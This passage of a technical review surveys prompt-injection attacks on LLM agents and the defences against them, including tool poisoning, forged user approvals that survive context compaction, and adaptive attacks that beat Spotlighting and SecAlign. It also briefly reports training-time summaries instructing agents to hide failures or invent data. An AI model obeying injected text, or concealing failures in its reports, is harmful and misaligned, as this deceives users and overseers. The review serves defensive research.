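| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection benchmark | not given | 20.0% in 15 |

Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the tool conflicts in IH-Benchmark and resisted every attack in the coding test, but it failed in most cases with a graphical interface. The setting and the strength of the attack can therefore matter as much as the model.

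Repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 4.7% chance per attempt, at least one of 100 attacks on Opus 4.5 would succeed about 99% of the time, but the actual rate was 63%. This is probably because some cases resist almost any number of attempts while others give way quickly. The 15-attempt figure for Opus 5 is impressive, but it doesn't measure how well the model would resist hundreds of attempts.

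According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. Attackers choose the attacks most likely to work, so that estimate may be too low.

Public competitions are a harder test because people can try different ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt succeeded only if the agent performed a harmful action and concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. Participants could see the full conversation, which a real attacker often can't.

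In the competition, robustness depended more on the model family and training method than on general capability. Attacks that worked on the most robust models transferred to many others, at rates of 44–81%, but attacks that worked on less robust models rarely worked on more robust ones. A developer who tests a new model only with attacks that broke an older, less robust one may therefore overestimate the new model's resistance.

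The results also depend on the choice of models and scoring method. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a mixture of older and newer models and found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded when a language model judged the runs, but 15.4% when fixed rules did.

Edelman and colleagues measured 29.7% for Claude Opus 5 with imitated user messages, far worse than the 0.2% its system card reports on the indirect injection benchmark. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and attacks differed, but they show that a low score on one benchmark is weak evidence about attacks the benchmark leaves out.

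## How applications assemble the context

The application decides which role each piece of text receives, so a model that ranks roles correctly can still give outside text too much authority. Some applications put outside text in a privileged role. Others label it correctly but lose the label later, when they save notes or shorten a long conversation history.

### Retrieved documents in the system role

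*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins used by more than 10,000 public websites. Fifteen of them can collect text from the site's pages and pass it to the model, so that the chatbot can answer questions about the products. Of these 15, seven put the text in the system role, four in the assistant role, three in the user role and only one in the tool role.

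The plugins collect all visible text, including customer reviews. When a review is placed in a system message, it has the same role label as the shop owner's instructions. A model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would therefore give the reviewer the same authority as the owner.

To see how common this exposure was, the researchers picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin and asked their chatbots about existing reviews. In 13 shops, the chatbot gave details found only in a customer's review. The true number may be higher, since some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

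Eight of the plugins sent the conversation history from the visitor's browser with every message and never checked whether the visitor had changed it. A visitor could rewrite the assistant's earlier replies and, in seven of the eight, add system messages. In controlled experiments, injected text got chatbots to do unauthorised tasks, such as writing code, in 25–100% of cases when the application broke the role boundaries and in 0–25% when it kept them. A strict system prompt could block such tasks but gave little protection against misuse of the chatbot's tools.

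OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells developers to pass untrusted text through user messages instead of developer messages. This gives the text lower priority, but the model is also meant to follow users' instructions, so it still has to distinguish the user's request from the untrusted text.

### Tool descriptions from third parties

Before an agent uses any tools, the application adds a description of each one to the context. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's service builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt. This causes no problem if the developer wrote the definitions, but many agents load tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs, and a stranger may have written the descriptions of those tools.

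*MCPTox* (2025) describes tool poisoning, an attack in which an attacker puts an instruction in a tool's description. The attack can work even if the agent never runs the tool, because the description enters the context when the application registers the tool. Earlier benchmarks didn't cover this attack because they tested only tool outputs.

A single tool description can reach many agents through a shared gateway. *Inside the Agent Stack*, from Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, describes a scenario in which an insider adds a malicious tool server to a gateway that a firm's finance teams share. Every agent connected to the gateway then discovers the new tool automatically, without any change to its code.

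An injection in a privileged position doesn't always work, though. *MCP-ITP* (2026) cites earlier research in which ordinary injections succeeded far less often in tool descriptions than in tool results. This may be because a tool result arrives while the agent is choosing its next step, whereas a description is in the context before the task begins.

### Notes in memory

Some assistants store notes from one session and load them into later ones. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates an attack on this feature. The team built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock that could read websites and summarised sessions with Amazon's default template. An attacker could use a web page to plant an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory. Unit 42 had left Bedrock's optional guardrails off, so the demonstration shows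 that the attack is possible but not how often it would work in a protected product.

In a later session, the model receives the stored note without the page it came from. It can take the source into account only if the note records the source. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, rewriting the memory preserved a claim but dropped the source's limits on how the agent could use that claim. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted.

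### Summaries of long histories

Every model has a context window, the maximum length of its input. When an agent's history approaches this limit, the application replaces the history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this context compaction and points out that discarded information does not reach the model for the rest of the session.

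*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compares how nine open-source coding agents pass the old conversation to the model that summarises it. Five join all the messages into one string and mark each speaker with a plain-text label. The other four keep the messages separate, with their roles intact. In each test, a tool result contained an imitation of the user's label, followed by a false statement that the user had approved a command.

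For the five agents that join the messages, 87–100% of summaries, depending on the agent, recorded the false approval as the user's own. None of the summaries from the other four agents did, though they often mentioned the false approval as something a document had contained. Each figure comes from only 15 runs on three models, but the difference is too large to be chance.

This is the same joined-string error that occurs in chat templates. Encoding control tokens correctly wouldn't fix it, because the labels are ordinary text. The labels still affect the outcome. An agent called pi treated the false approval as the user's in 87% of cases with the imitated label and 6% without it.

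Dabirsiaghi then gave the summaries to a fresh agent that could run commands without asking permission. The agent ran the attacker's command in all five trials with a context of about 26,000 tokens, but in only two of five with about 263,000. A genuine approval from the user produced the same results, so the agent was apparently more cautious in the longer context but had not detected the forgery. In live runs of pi, the attack worked only about half the time, partly because the agent had often inspected the suspicious page beforehand and the summary included its doubts.

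An application can prevent this by keeping the roles or by altering any imitated labels before it joins the messages. It can also check each claim the summary attributes to the user against the user's real messages, which it still has. This check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate content. A rule in the summariser's prompt against following injected instructions stopped only 13–25%. That is unsurprising, since the summariser can record a forged request accurately without following it.

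### The web page before and after a summary

Suppose again that the web page's 20 embedded tokens contain a request to include the shop's phone number, this time at the end of every summary. At first, the application labels the page correctly as tool output. The tool marker and the surrounding text both indicate that the request came from the page, so under OpenAI's rules the model should leave the number out.

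The conversation then continues until the application compacts it into 200 tokens of notes. A 20-token line in the notes now records that the user wants summaries to end with the shop's phone number. The application puts the notes into a user message, and the user types a new request of 15 tokens. With the 60-token system prompt, the context is 275 tokens long.

| | Page labelled as tool output | After the summary |
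|---|---|---|
| Length of the context | 3,072 tokens | 275 tokens |
| Marked role of the phone number request | tool | user |
| Its share of the context | 0.7% | 7.3% |
| Text around it | The rest of the web page | Notes about the user's wishes |
| Evidence that it came from the page | Role marker and surrounding text | None |
| Response under the authority rules | Leave the number out | Include the number |

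The request's share of the context has grown about elevenfold, but it is more serious that the context no longer shows where the request came from. A model that identified and ranked roles perfectly would now include the phone number, because the request appears in the context as the user's.

A safer note would be "The page contained a request to add the shop's phone number." It is about as long and shows that the request came from the page.

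### Permissions that nobody gave

Summaries can also introduce false permissions without an attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small open models record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, each with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. On new tasks, at least 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's presented a forbidden action as approved. Invented restrictions were more common, at 1.2% and 2.4%. In one case, a colleague approved a change and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary still presented the approval as valid.

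Chu measured the effect of these sentences by replacing them with neutral filler and rerunning the agent from the same point. Replacing false approvals reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu decided to pool the first set of runs after seeing the data, which makes that result less certain. A planned test of invented restrictions found no significant effect on how often the agent asked for confirmation.

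The system prompt originally contained the sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where such requirements come from, the share of summaries containing invented restrictions on new tasks fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

Chu also cites OpenAI's reports that models in training wrote some summaries containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

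### Rules lost when the context is full

Compaction can also remove a genuine rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of work, the models received a request that would break the rule. No model broke it while it was still in the context. After compaction, violations rose to 30%. They stayed at 0% when the summary preserved the rule and reached 38% when it didn't.

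The effect depended on the rule's original role. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which many applications preserve in full. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Compaction increased violations of company-specific rules far more than violations of general safety norms, which models also learn in training.

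Chen deliberately used short summaries. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%. An attacker can add text that makes the summariser more likely to omit the rule. Once the rule is gone, an ordinary request can lead the agent to break it without further injection.

Long coding sessions show a similar pattern. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction was six times as likely to drop users' instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as their descriptions of what to build. Yet forced compaction barely changed the benchmark scores of models with million-token context windows, so a developer who watches only those scores could easily miss the problem.

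One remedy is to copy the rules back into the context word for word after each compaction. In Chen's main tests, this brought violations back to 0% and used about 47 tokens. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports another test in which compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average, while extracting and copying them separately preserved most of them. But the application has to know which rules are genuine. If it mistakes the phone number request in the compacted notes for a user's rule, it will preserve that too.

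### Delimiters, marked words and encoded text

An application that keeps track of a document's source still has to convey that source to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes tests at Microsoft of three ways to do this. Each changes how the document looks and adds an explanation to the system prompt, along with an instruction not to obey anything in the document. The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents in which the injection told the model to reply with a single keyword. The table gives results for GPT-3.5.

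| Method | Change to the document | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | About 50–60% when summarising |
| Delimiters | Symbols before and after it | About half the undefended rate |
| Marking every word | A special character in place of every space | 3.1% when summarising, 8.0% when answering questions |
| Encoding | Rewritten in a code such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols | 0.0% when summarising, 1.8% when answering questions |

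Adding a warning to the system prompt without changing the document had almost no effect on GPT-3.5. Delimiters mark only the edges of the document, and an attacker who learns which symbols the application uses can insert more of them. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended marking every word as a minimum. The marker can be a character reserved for private use, and the application first removes any existing copies from the document so that nobody can forge it.

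Marking every word didn't reduce GPT-3.5's accuracy on four language benchmarks. Encoding the text reduced it severely, though GPT-4 still did well on most tasks. The near-zero attack rates for encoding come from GPT-3.5, so injections may have failed simply because the model couldn't decode them properly.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest to attack an email assistant, had a similar result. Almost no attacks on the small model Phi-3 succeeded when Spotlighting was combined with a long context, perhaps because the model couldn't process the formatting.

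Google DeepMind tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters, and summaries kept most of their quality. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that the markers work mainly by breaking up the usual tokens of the injected text, which makes the model less likely to act on that text. If this explanation is right, much of the protection comes from making the instruction harder to process rather than from telling the model its source.

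### Repeating the request

An application can also use prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, closer to the reply. *AgentDojo* (2024) tested this by repeating the request after every tool call. It helped against the benchmark's own attack, but according to the paper, it probably would not withstand adaptive attacks, since an injection can also refer to instructions that come after it.

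*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated AgentDojo's results for GPT-4o on 76 tasks. Attacks succeeded in 40.2% of cases with delimiters and 25.4% with the request repeated. In a separate run of the benchmark, *NOMOS* (2026) measured an attack success rate of 46.5% with no defence, 36.5% with delimiters and 31.9% with repetition.

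Neither method lowers task quality much, and repetition can improve it. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 67.1% of the 76 tasks with no defence, 69.7% with delimiters and 82.9% with the request repeated, presumably because the repetition kept it on the task. The effect of repetition varies between models. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it raised GPT-4o's completion rate under attack from 60.9% to 69.9% but lowered another model's from 47.3% to 43.1%.

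Newer models may gain little from either method on old attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried AgentDojo's standard attack on two models from 2026 and got no successes in 20 attempts on each, even without a defence, so there was nothing for a defence to improve. With Spotlighting, one model made the attacker's payment twice, but two cases are too few to show that the defence did harm.

### Adaptive attacks

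In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested delimiters (Spotlighting) and repetition on AgentDojo, using an automated search that revised its attacks after each attempt. The benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the revised ones succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. In a separateTest contest, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against repetition. These counts don't show which defence is stronger, because the number of attempts may have differed.

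One successful approach presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user had asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't counter this, since the agent may treat the attacker's task as part of that request. Nasr and colleagues noticed no difference in the kinds of attack that succeeded with and without these defences.

*PISmith* (2026), which introduced one of the automated attackers that He and colleagues used, has a closer comparison. On Qwen3-4B, repetition left ordinary task accuracy at 74% and lowered the success rate of a fixed combined attack from 85% to 76%. The adaptive attacker succeeded on its first attempt 92% of the time without repetition and 91% with it. The versions of Spotlighting in these adaptive tests used delimiters, so the tests don't settle how well marking every word or encoding the text would hold up on a current model.

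### What a label can't do

All these measures give the model better information about where text came from, but the model still has to use it. *NOMOS* says such defences "only ask the model to be more careful". *PARSE* (2026), which studies agents in professional fields, notes that delimiters don't help the model recognise an injection that resembles the document's normal content. Repetition likewise works only if the model attributes the injected text to the document.

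An application can also limit what the model can do. In the GPT-4o comparison, before the agent started work, a filter chose the tools the user's task required. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time with the filter, compared with 40.2% with delimiters, and the agent completed the same share of harmless tasks. If the filter has removed the email tool, the agent can't send an email, whatever role it assigns to the text on a page. The filter can't help when the user's task requires the tool the attacker wants to misuse.

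OpenAI also advises developers to extract only fixed fields from untrusted text where they can. A field that accepts only a number can pass on a product's price but not a sentence addressed to the assistant. This suits a price comparison better than the summary in the web page example, because the model has to read the page's free text to summarise it.

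## Building the line between instructions and data into the model

Delimiters, marked words and repeated requests change only the text a model receives. Researchers have also tried changing the model itself, either by training it to ignore instructions in one part of its input or by giving it a second input that labels each token. They aim for instruction–data separation, where the model takes information from text marked as data but never follows instructions in it.

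### A score for separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, defined this property formally. They treat a model as a function g(s, d) of an instruction s and some data d, whose output is a probability distribution over responses. To test it, they add an extra instruction x, the probe, to either input. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ],

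where + joins two texts, D measures how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of s, d and x. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score zero, because it would receive the same text wherever the probe was.

Nobody can compute this score for a real model, which has far too many possible responses. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear by chance. In one example, the model has to judge whether a sentence about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. If the response contains "murder", the model has answered the probe. The practical scores are

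separation = (answers given only with the probe in the instruction) / (all answers given with the probe in the instruction)

utility = (all answers given with the probe in the instruction) / (all cases).

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instruction, and 20 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation is 60/80, or 75%, and its utility is 80%.

The test set has 9,160 cases. The system prompt served as the instruction and the user's message as the data. The table shows results for the models as released, with the best of several warning prompts, and after fine-tuning for separation. Each cell gives separation, then utility.

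| Model | As released | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% / 83.3% | 62.6% / 59.7% | 93.3% / 16.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% / 36.7% | 92.4% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 30.1% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% / 67.8% | 52.6% / 62.3% | 95.5% / 50.0% |

Fine-tuning produced high separation, but the models also stopped answering many probes they should have answered. GPT-4 avoided this trade-off, though it had helped to write the test set, which may have given it an advantage. Within a model family, the less capable model often had the higher separation score. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once and so leave the probe unanswered.

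These models are old, and frontier models now resist many injected instructions. The separation score also tests only whether a model obeys instructions in its data, not whether it uses the data. A model that ignored its data completely would never answer a probe placed there, so it would score perfectly on separation. The utility score wouldn't reveal the problem because it counts only probes in the instruction.

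### Recipes and setup guides

Some data consists mostly of instructions. A model can mention preheating the oven in its summary of a recipe without obeying the recipe. But it can easily slip from reporting instructions to following them. Zverev and colleagues set up an email assistant on Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, and asked it only to summarise some emails. In one email, a co-worker asked for a confirmation, and the assistant sent it. The request was genuine, but it was addressed to the user rather than the assistant.

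A setup guide is a harder case, because an agent asked to install a program by following the guide has to carry out steps that a stranger wrote. The application could move the guide to the instruction input, but any malicious step would move with it. If the guide stays in the data input, a model with strict separation can't do what the user asked.

OpenAI's rules let a user delegate authority to such a guide, but the model still has to work out which steps the user meant to authorise. A malicious step could look much like a legitimate one. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that their method has this limit, and they restrict strict separation to content that the user wants the model only to read and analyse.

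### StruQ and its reserved markers

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines a filter with training. Software puts the developer's prompt and the data in separate sections, marks the sections with control tokens, and deletes any copies of these markers from the data. It repeats the deletion until no copies remain, because removing one marker can join the pieces of another.

The researchers then trained base versions of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B to respond only to the prompt section. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In about a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the rest, they put an invented response and imitation markers before the added instruction to make the original task look finished. The target response always answered the prompt and ignored the addition.

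The table gives attack success rates on 208 tasks in which the injection asked for a fixed phrase.

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Near copies of the markers | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Injections revised by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Token search guided by gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

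The last attack needs access to the model's weights because it uses gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. The filter can't remove near copies of the markers, so the low rates in that row must come from training. But training on simple attacks protected the model much less against injections that a program had optimised for each task. The general quality of the responses hardly changed.

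### Preference pairs in SecAlign

StruQ's training raises the probability of the right response but doesn't directly lower the probability of the one the attacker wants. In a classifier with two possible answers, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. But a language model can write an enormous number of responses, so training may make the right one more likely and still leave the attacker's fairly likely.

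*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) trained models on preference pairs. Each example has an input x that contains an injection, a desired response y₊ and an undesired response y₋. In one example, the developer asks for a Python function that performs the task given in the data. The data contains that task, checking whether a number is prime, followed by an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist. The desired response is the function, and the undesired response is an answer about dinosaurs. Both responses come from an ordinary training set, where y₋ is the correct answer to the example from which the injected question was taken.

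The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β · log[π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy from before training, β is 0.1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then lowers the log-probability of the undesired response by 20 and leaves that of the desired response unchanged, the loss falls to about 0.13.

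In tests on Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the undesired response to about −140 and SecAlign to about −300. The strongest optimised attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral 7B, the success rates were 89%, 27% and 1%. SecAlign didn't lower the quality of either model's ordinary responses on a standard test of single requests.

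Those results did not hold for longer inputs or newer attacks. On the full-length papers in *LongPIBench*, injections usually succeeded against MetaSecAlign 8B, a later model in the same line. Learned attacks also succeed against the 70-billion-parameter version.

### A learned vector for every role

Role markers appear only at the edges of a message, so almost all the tokens on a long web page carry no label of their own. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that the signal from the markers may fade over a long text. Their method labels every token. A token's starting vector is called its embedding. With Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), token j starts with

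eⱼ = E_token(tⱼ) + E_role(rⱼ),

where rⱼ is one of four roles: system, user, data or output. Training sets one vector for each role. In the web page example, all 3,000 tokens of the page would get the same added vector, including the 20 in the embedded instruction. Software supplies the role, as it does with the gap in position numbers, so nobody can forge it by writing text.

ISE raised average resistance to indirect injection by up to 15.75 percentage points on one set of tests. The gain was up to 18.68 points on another set, which also covered direct injection and harmful requests. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the method with a second learned vector for each role.

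### Rotated embeddings in ASIDE

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding a vector to them. Their method splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a).

For example, the rotation turns (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Every word therefore has two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data, without any new parameters. The model needs further training to learn to use the rotated embeddings.

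Zverev and colleagues trained six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary requests that contained no attacks. They compared ASIDE with ISE and with a standard model that had reserved markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. ASIDE's separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than the standard model's. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six models.

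| Test | Standard model | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections in text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| Injections in material about code | 15.4% | 14.6% | 8.7% |
| Injections at the end of the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| Injections at the beginning and end of the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |
| Tensor Trust | 45.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| Gandalf | 56.1% | 52.8% | 46.7% |

ISE made little difference here, unlike in Wu and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which result is more typical. ASIDE helped in every row, but many attacks still worked.

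Probes of the models' internal vectors suggest why rotation did better. In Llama 3.1 8B, with either method, a linear classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data just after the embedding step. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about the standard model's level with ISE but stayed higher with ASIDE.

Another experiment, by Zverev and colleagues, tested whether the embeddings themselves affect how often the model follows an injection. They left the injected words in place and replaced only their data embeddings with instruction embeddings. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often, so the change in embeddings must have made the difference.

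All these tests used a single request and response. When Shilov and colleagues tried ASIDE on agents, a version of gpt-oss-20b with rotated embeddings completed only about 10% of AgentDojo's tasks and almost none on three other benchmarks, because it could no longer call tools properly. Three of ASIDE's authors also worked on that comparison, so the poor results are unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the method.

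### Gates on attention heads

Shilov and colleagues apply the labels to attention instead of embeddings. Each token belongs to one of three channels. The trusted channel usually contains the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output. The untrusted channel contains tool output, and the template channel contains the role markers. Every attention head learns how strongly a token in one channel should attend to tokens in another.

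The method adds one term to the usual attention score. For the last token n and an earlier token j, with channels cₙ and cⱼ, the weight is

aⱼ = softmaxⱼ( (q · kⱼ)/√d + log σ(g[cₙ, cⱼ]) ).

g is a learned number for that head and pair of channels, and σ turns it into a gate between 0 and 1. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding log σ(g) to the token's score multiplies its share by σ(g) before the shares are scaled to add up to one.

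Suppose a head attends to three tokens: one from the user's request, one from an injected instruction and one from a role marker.

| Token | Score | Weight without gates | Gate | Score with gate | Weight with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 2 | 0.42 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| Injected instruction | 2 | 0.42 | 0.1 | −0.30 | 0.07 |
| Role marker | 1 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

(A gate can only get very close to 1, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The injected token and the user's token started with equal weight, but the injected token ended with a tenth as much as the user's. If an attacker found wording that raised the injected token's score by 2.3, the weights would be equal again.

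A gate's effect also depends on the length of the text it applies to. If every token in the web page example had the same score, a gate of 0.1 would reduce the page's 3,000 tokens to the equivalent of 300. The 72 trusted tokens' share of the weight would rise from about 2% to 19%, leaving the page with 81%. Gates on many heads can have a strong combined effect, but each one still lets information from the page through.

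If all the tokens are in one channel, the gates cancel out and a standard model behaves exactly as it did before. In gpt-oss-20b, the cancellation isn't exact after training because the model has a separate attention sink with its own gate. The method trains only 46,080 parameters in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 349 million for SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues trained both on the same preference pairs, using an updated version of SecAlign's training method.

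### Learned attacks on the gated models

Shilov and colleagues tested the gates against adaptive attacks using RL-Hammer, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. It uses only the target's responses, not its weights. They trained a separate attacker against each version of gpt-oss-20b and another against GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Each attacker was trained on 310 InjecAgent cases, and the table gives success rates on 100 others.

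| Attacker trained against | gpt-oss-20b | With SecAlign | With gates | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 95% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20b with gates | 89% | 46% | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% | 36% |

The benchmark's fixed attacks never succeeded against any of these models, so a test using only those attacks would have found no difference between them. On Llama 3.3 70B, the highest attack success rates were 99% without a defence, 82% with SecAlign and 1% with gates.

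The attacker trained against the gated model was less successful at attacking it than the attacker trained against SecAlign. It had succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, compared with 80.2% for the SecAlign attacker, so it had few successes to learn from. The 10% figure may therefore partly reflect a weakness of this type of attacker. A better attacker might start from attacks that already work a little.

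White-box attacks, which use the model's weights, support this caution. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol spend 50 rounds improving a strong existing attack for use against the gated model. The final version searched for a string of 120 tokens to add to the injection. They ran it on 100 AgentDojo and 100 InjecAgent cases and measured how much computation it needed to succeed on half of them.

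| Benchmark | Without gates (original model and SecAlign) | With gates | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ operations | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6–2.7 times |
| InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ operations | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ | 3.2–3.6 times |

SecAlign added almost nothing to the effort this attack takes, while the gates roughly tripled it. The gates are an improvement, but an attacker with three times the resources could make up the difference. The attack requires the model's weights, which are public for gpt-oss-20b but not for closed models.

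### What the defences cost

Some of SecAlign's drawbacks appear only when the input differs from its training data. The table compares accuracy on two standard tests: MMLU-Pro, which covers professional and academic knowledge, and GSM8K, which covers school mathematics. In some versions of the tests, the prompt included worked examples before the question. All of the prompt text was trusted.

| Test | Model | No defence | SecAlign | ASIDE | Gates |
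|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no examples | gpt-oss-20b | 72.0% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
| Knowledge, five examples | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 67.2% |
| Knowledge, five examples | Llama 3.3 70B | 56.3% | 16.1% | not tested | 54.8% |
| Mathematics, one example | Llama 3.3 70B | 93.7% | 2.0% | not tested | 93.2% |

Llama with SecAlign often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. Its training inputs had contained a real instruction followed by one to ignore, so it had apparently learned to ignore whatever came later, even in trusted text. It had similar trouble in conversations. After a question about Thai food, it answered a new request about chocolate chip cookies with a recipe for pad thai.

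This is another shortcut like those Wang and colleagues found when they trained models to separate roles. The gates were trained on the same narrow data but didn't show the problem. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to the gates having few trainable values, which can only change how strongly one channel attends to another. More varied training data might also have helped SecAlign.

The results for agents are more mixed. On AgentDojo, attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 23.1% of cases without a defence, 2.1% with SecAlign and 0.9% with gates. Under attack, the model completed 36.2% of its tasks without a defence, 63.9% with SecAlign and 52.4% with gates. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of agents in changing environments, gates lowered the completion rate with no attacks from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%.

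### What the gates changed inside the model

Most of the learned gates reduced attention to untrusted text, but a minority increased it. A simpler method is to reduce attention to untrusted text by the same amount in every head. On AgentDojo, this lowered the attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b to 1.5%, but the model completed only 50.8% of its tasks under attack. With learned gates, it completed 59.6%, and 1.1% of attacks succeeded.

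Shilov and colleagues suspected that the heads with increased attention help the model detect injections. To test this, they had the model summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, switching off the gates on one group of heads at a time.

| Active gates | Followed the injection | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only those that reduce attention to untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
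| Only those that increase it | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The detection rates support their idea but also show a drawback of the full method. The gated model flagged injections less than a third as often as the original, and a user whose assistant quietly ignores an attack won't learn that the page or email is malicious. Either group of gates alone lowered the rate in the other column by about the same amount, but that rate was already below 1% in the original model, so this test is weak evidence about which gates provide the protection.

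The researchers also trained Ye and colleagues' role probes on gpt-oss-20b, with and without the gates. In AgentDojo tasks, the probes identified tool output much more accurately in the gated model and gave injected text a lower user score. Better role perception accompanied better resistance, as Ye and colleagues' theory would predict. But the gates also directly limit how much injected text reaches the rest of the context, so better role perception may not have caused the resistance.

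### Does a single channel make prompt injection unfixable?

People often argue that prompt injection is a permanent flaw because a language model receives all its input through one channel. StruQ traces the pattern back to early payphones, where a 2,600 Hz tone signalled to the exchange that the caller had hung up. The tone travelled on the same line as the caller's voice, so people could make free calls by blowing a toy whistle from a cereal box that produced the same tone. Telephone companies stopped this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

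For language models, the argument goes like this:

1. When commands and data share a channel, whoever controls the data can imitate a command.
2. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.
3. The model processes every token in the same way, because all it does is predict the next one.
4. Any distinction it learns between instructions and data is only a tendency, so some input will get past it.
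5. Therefore nobody can fix prompt injection as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

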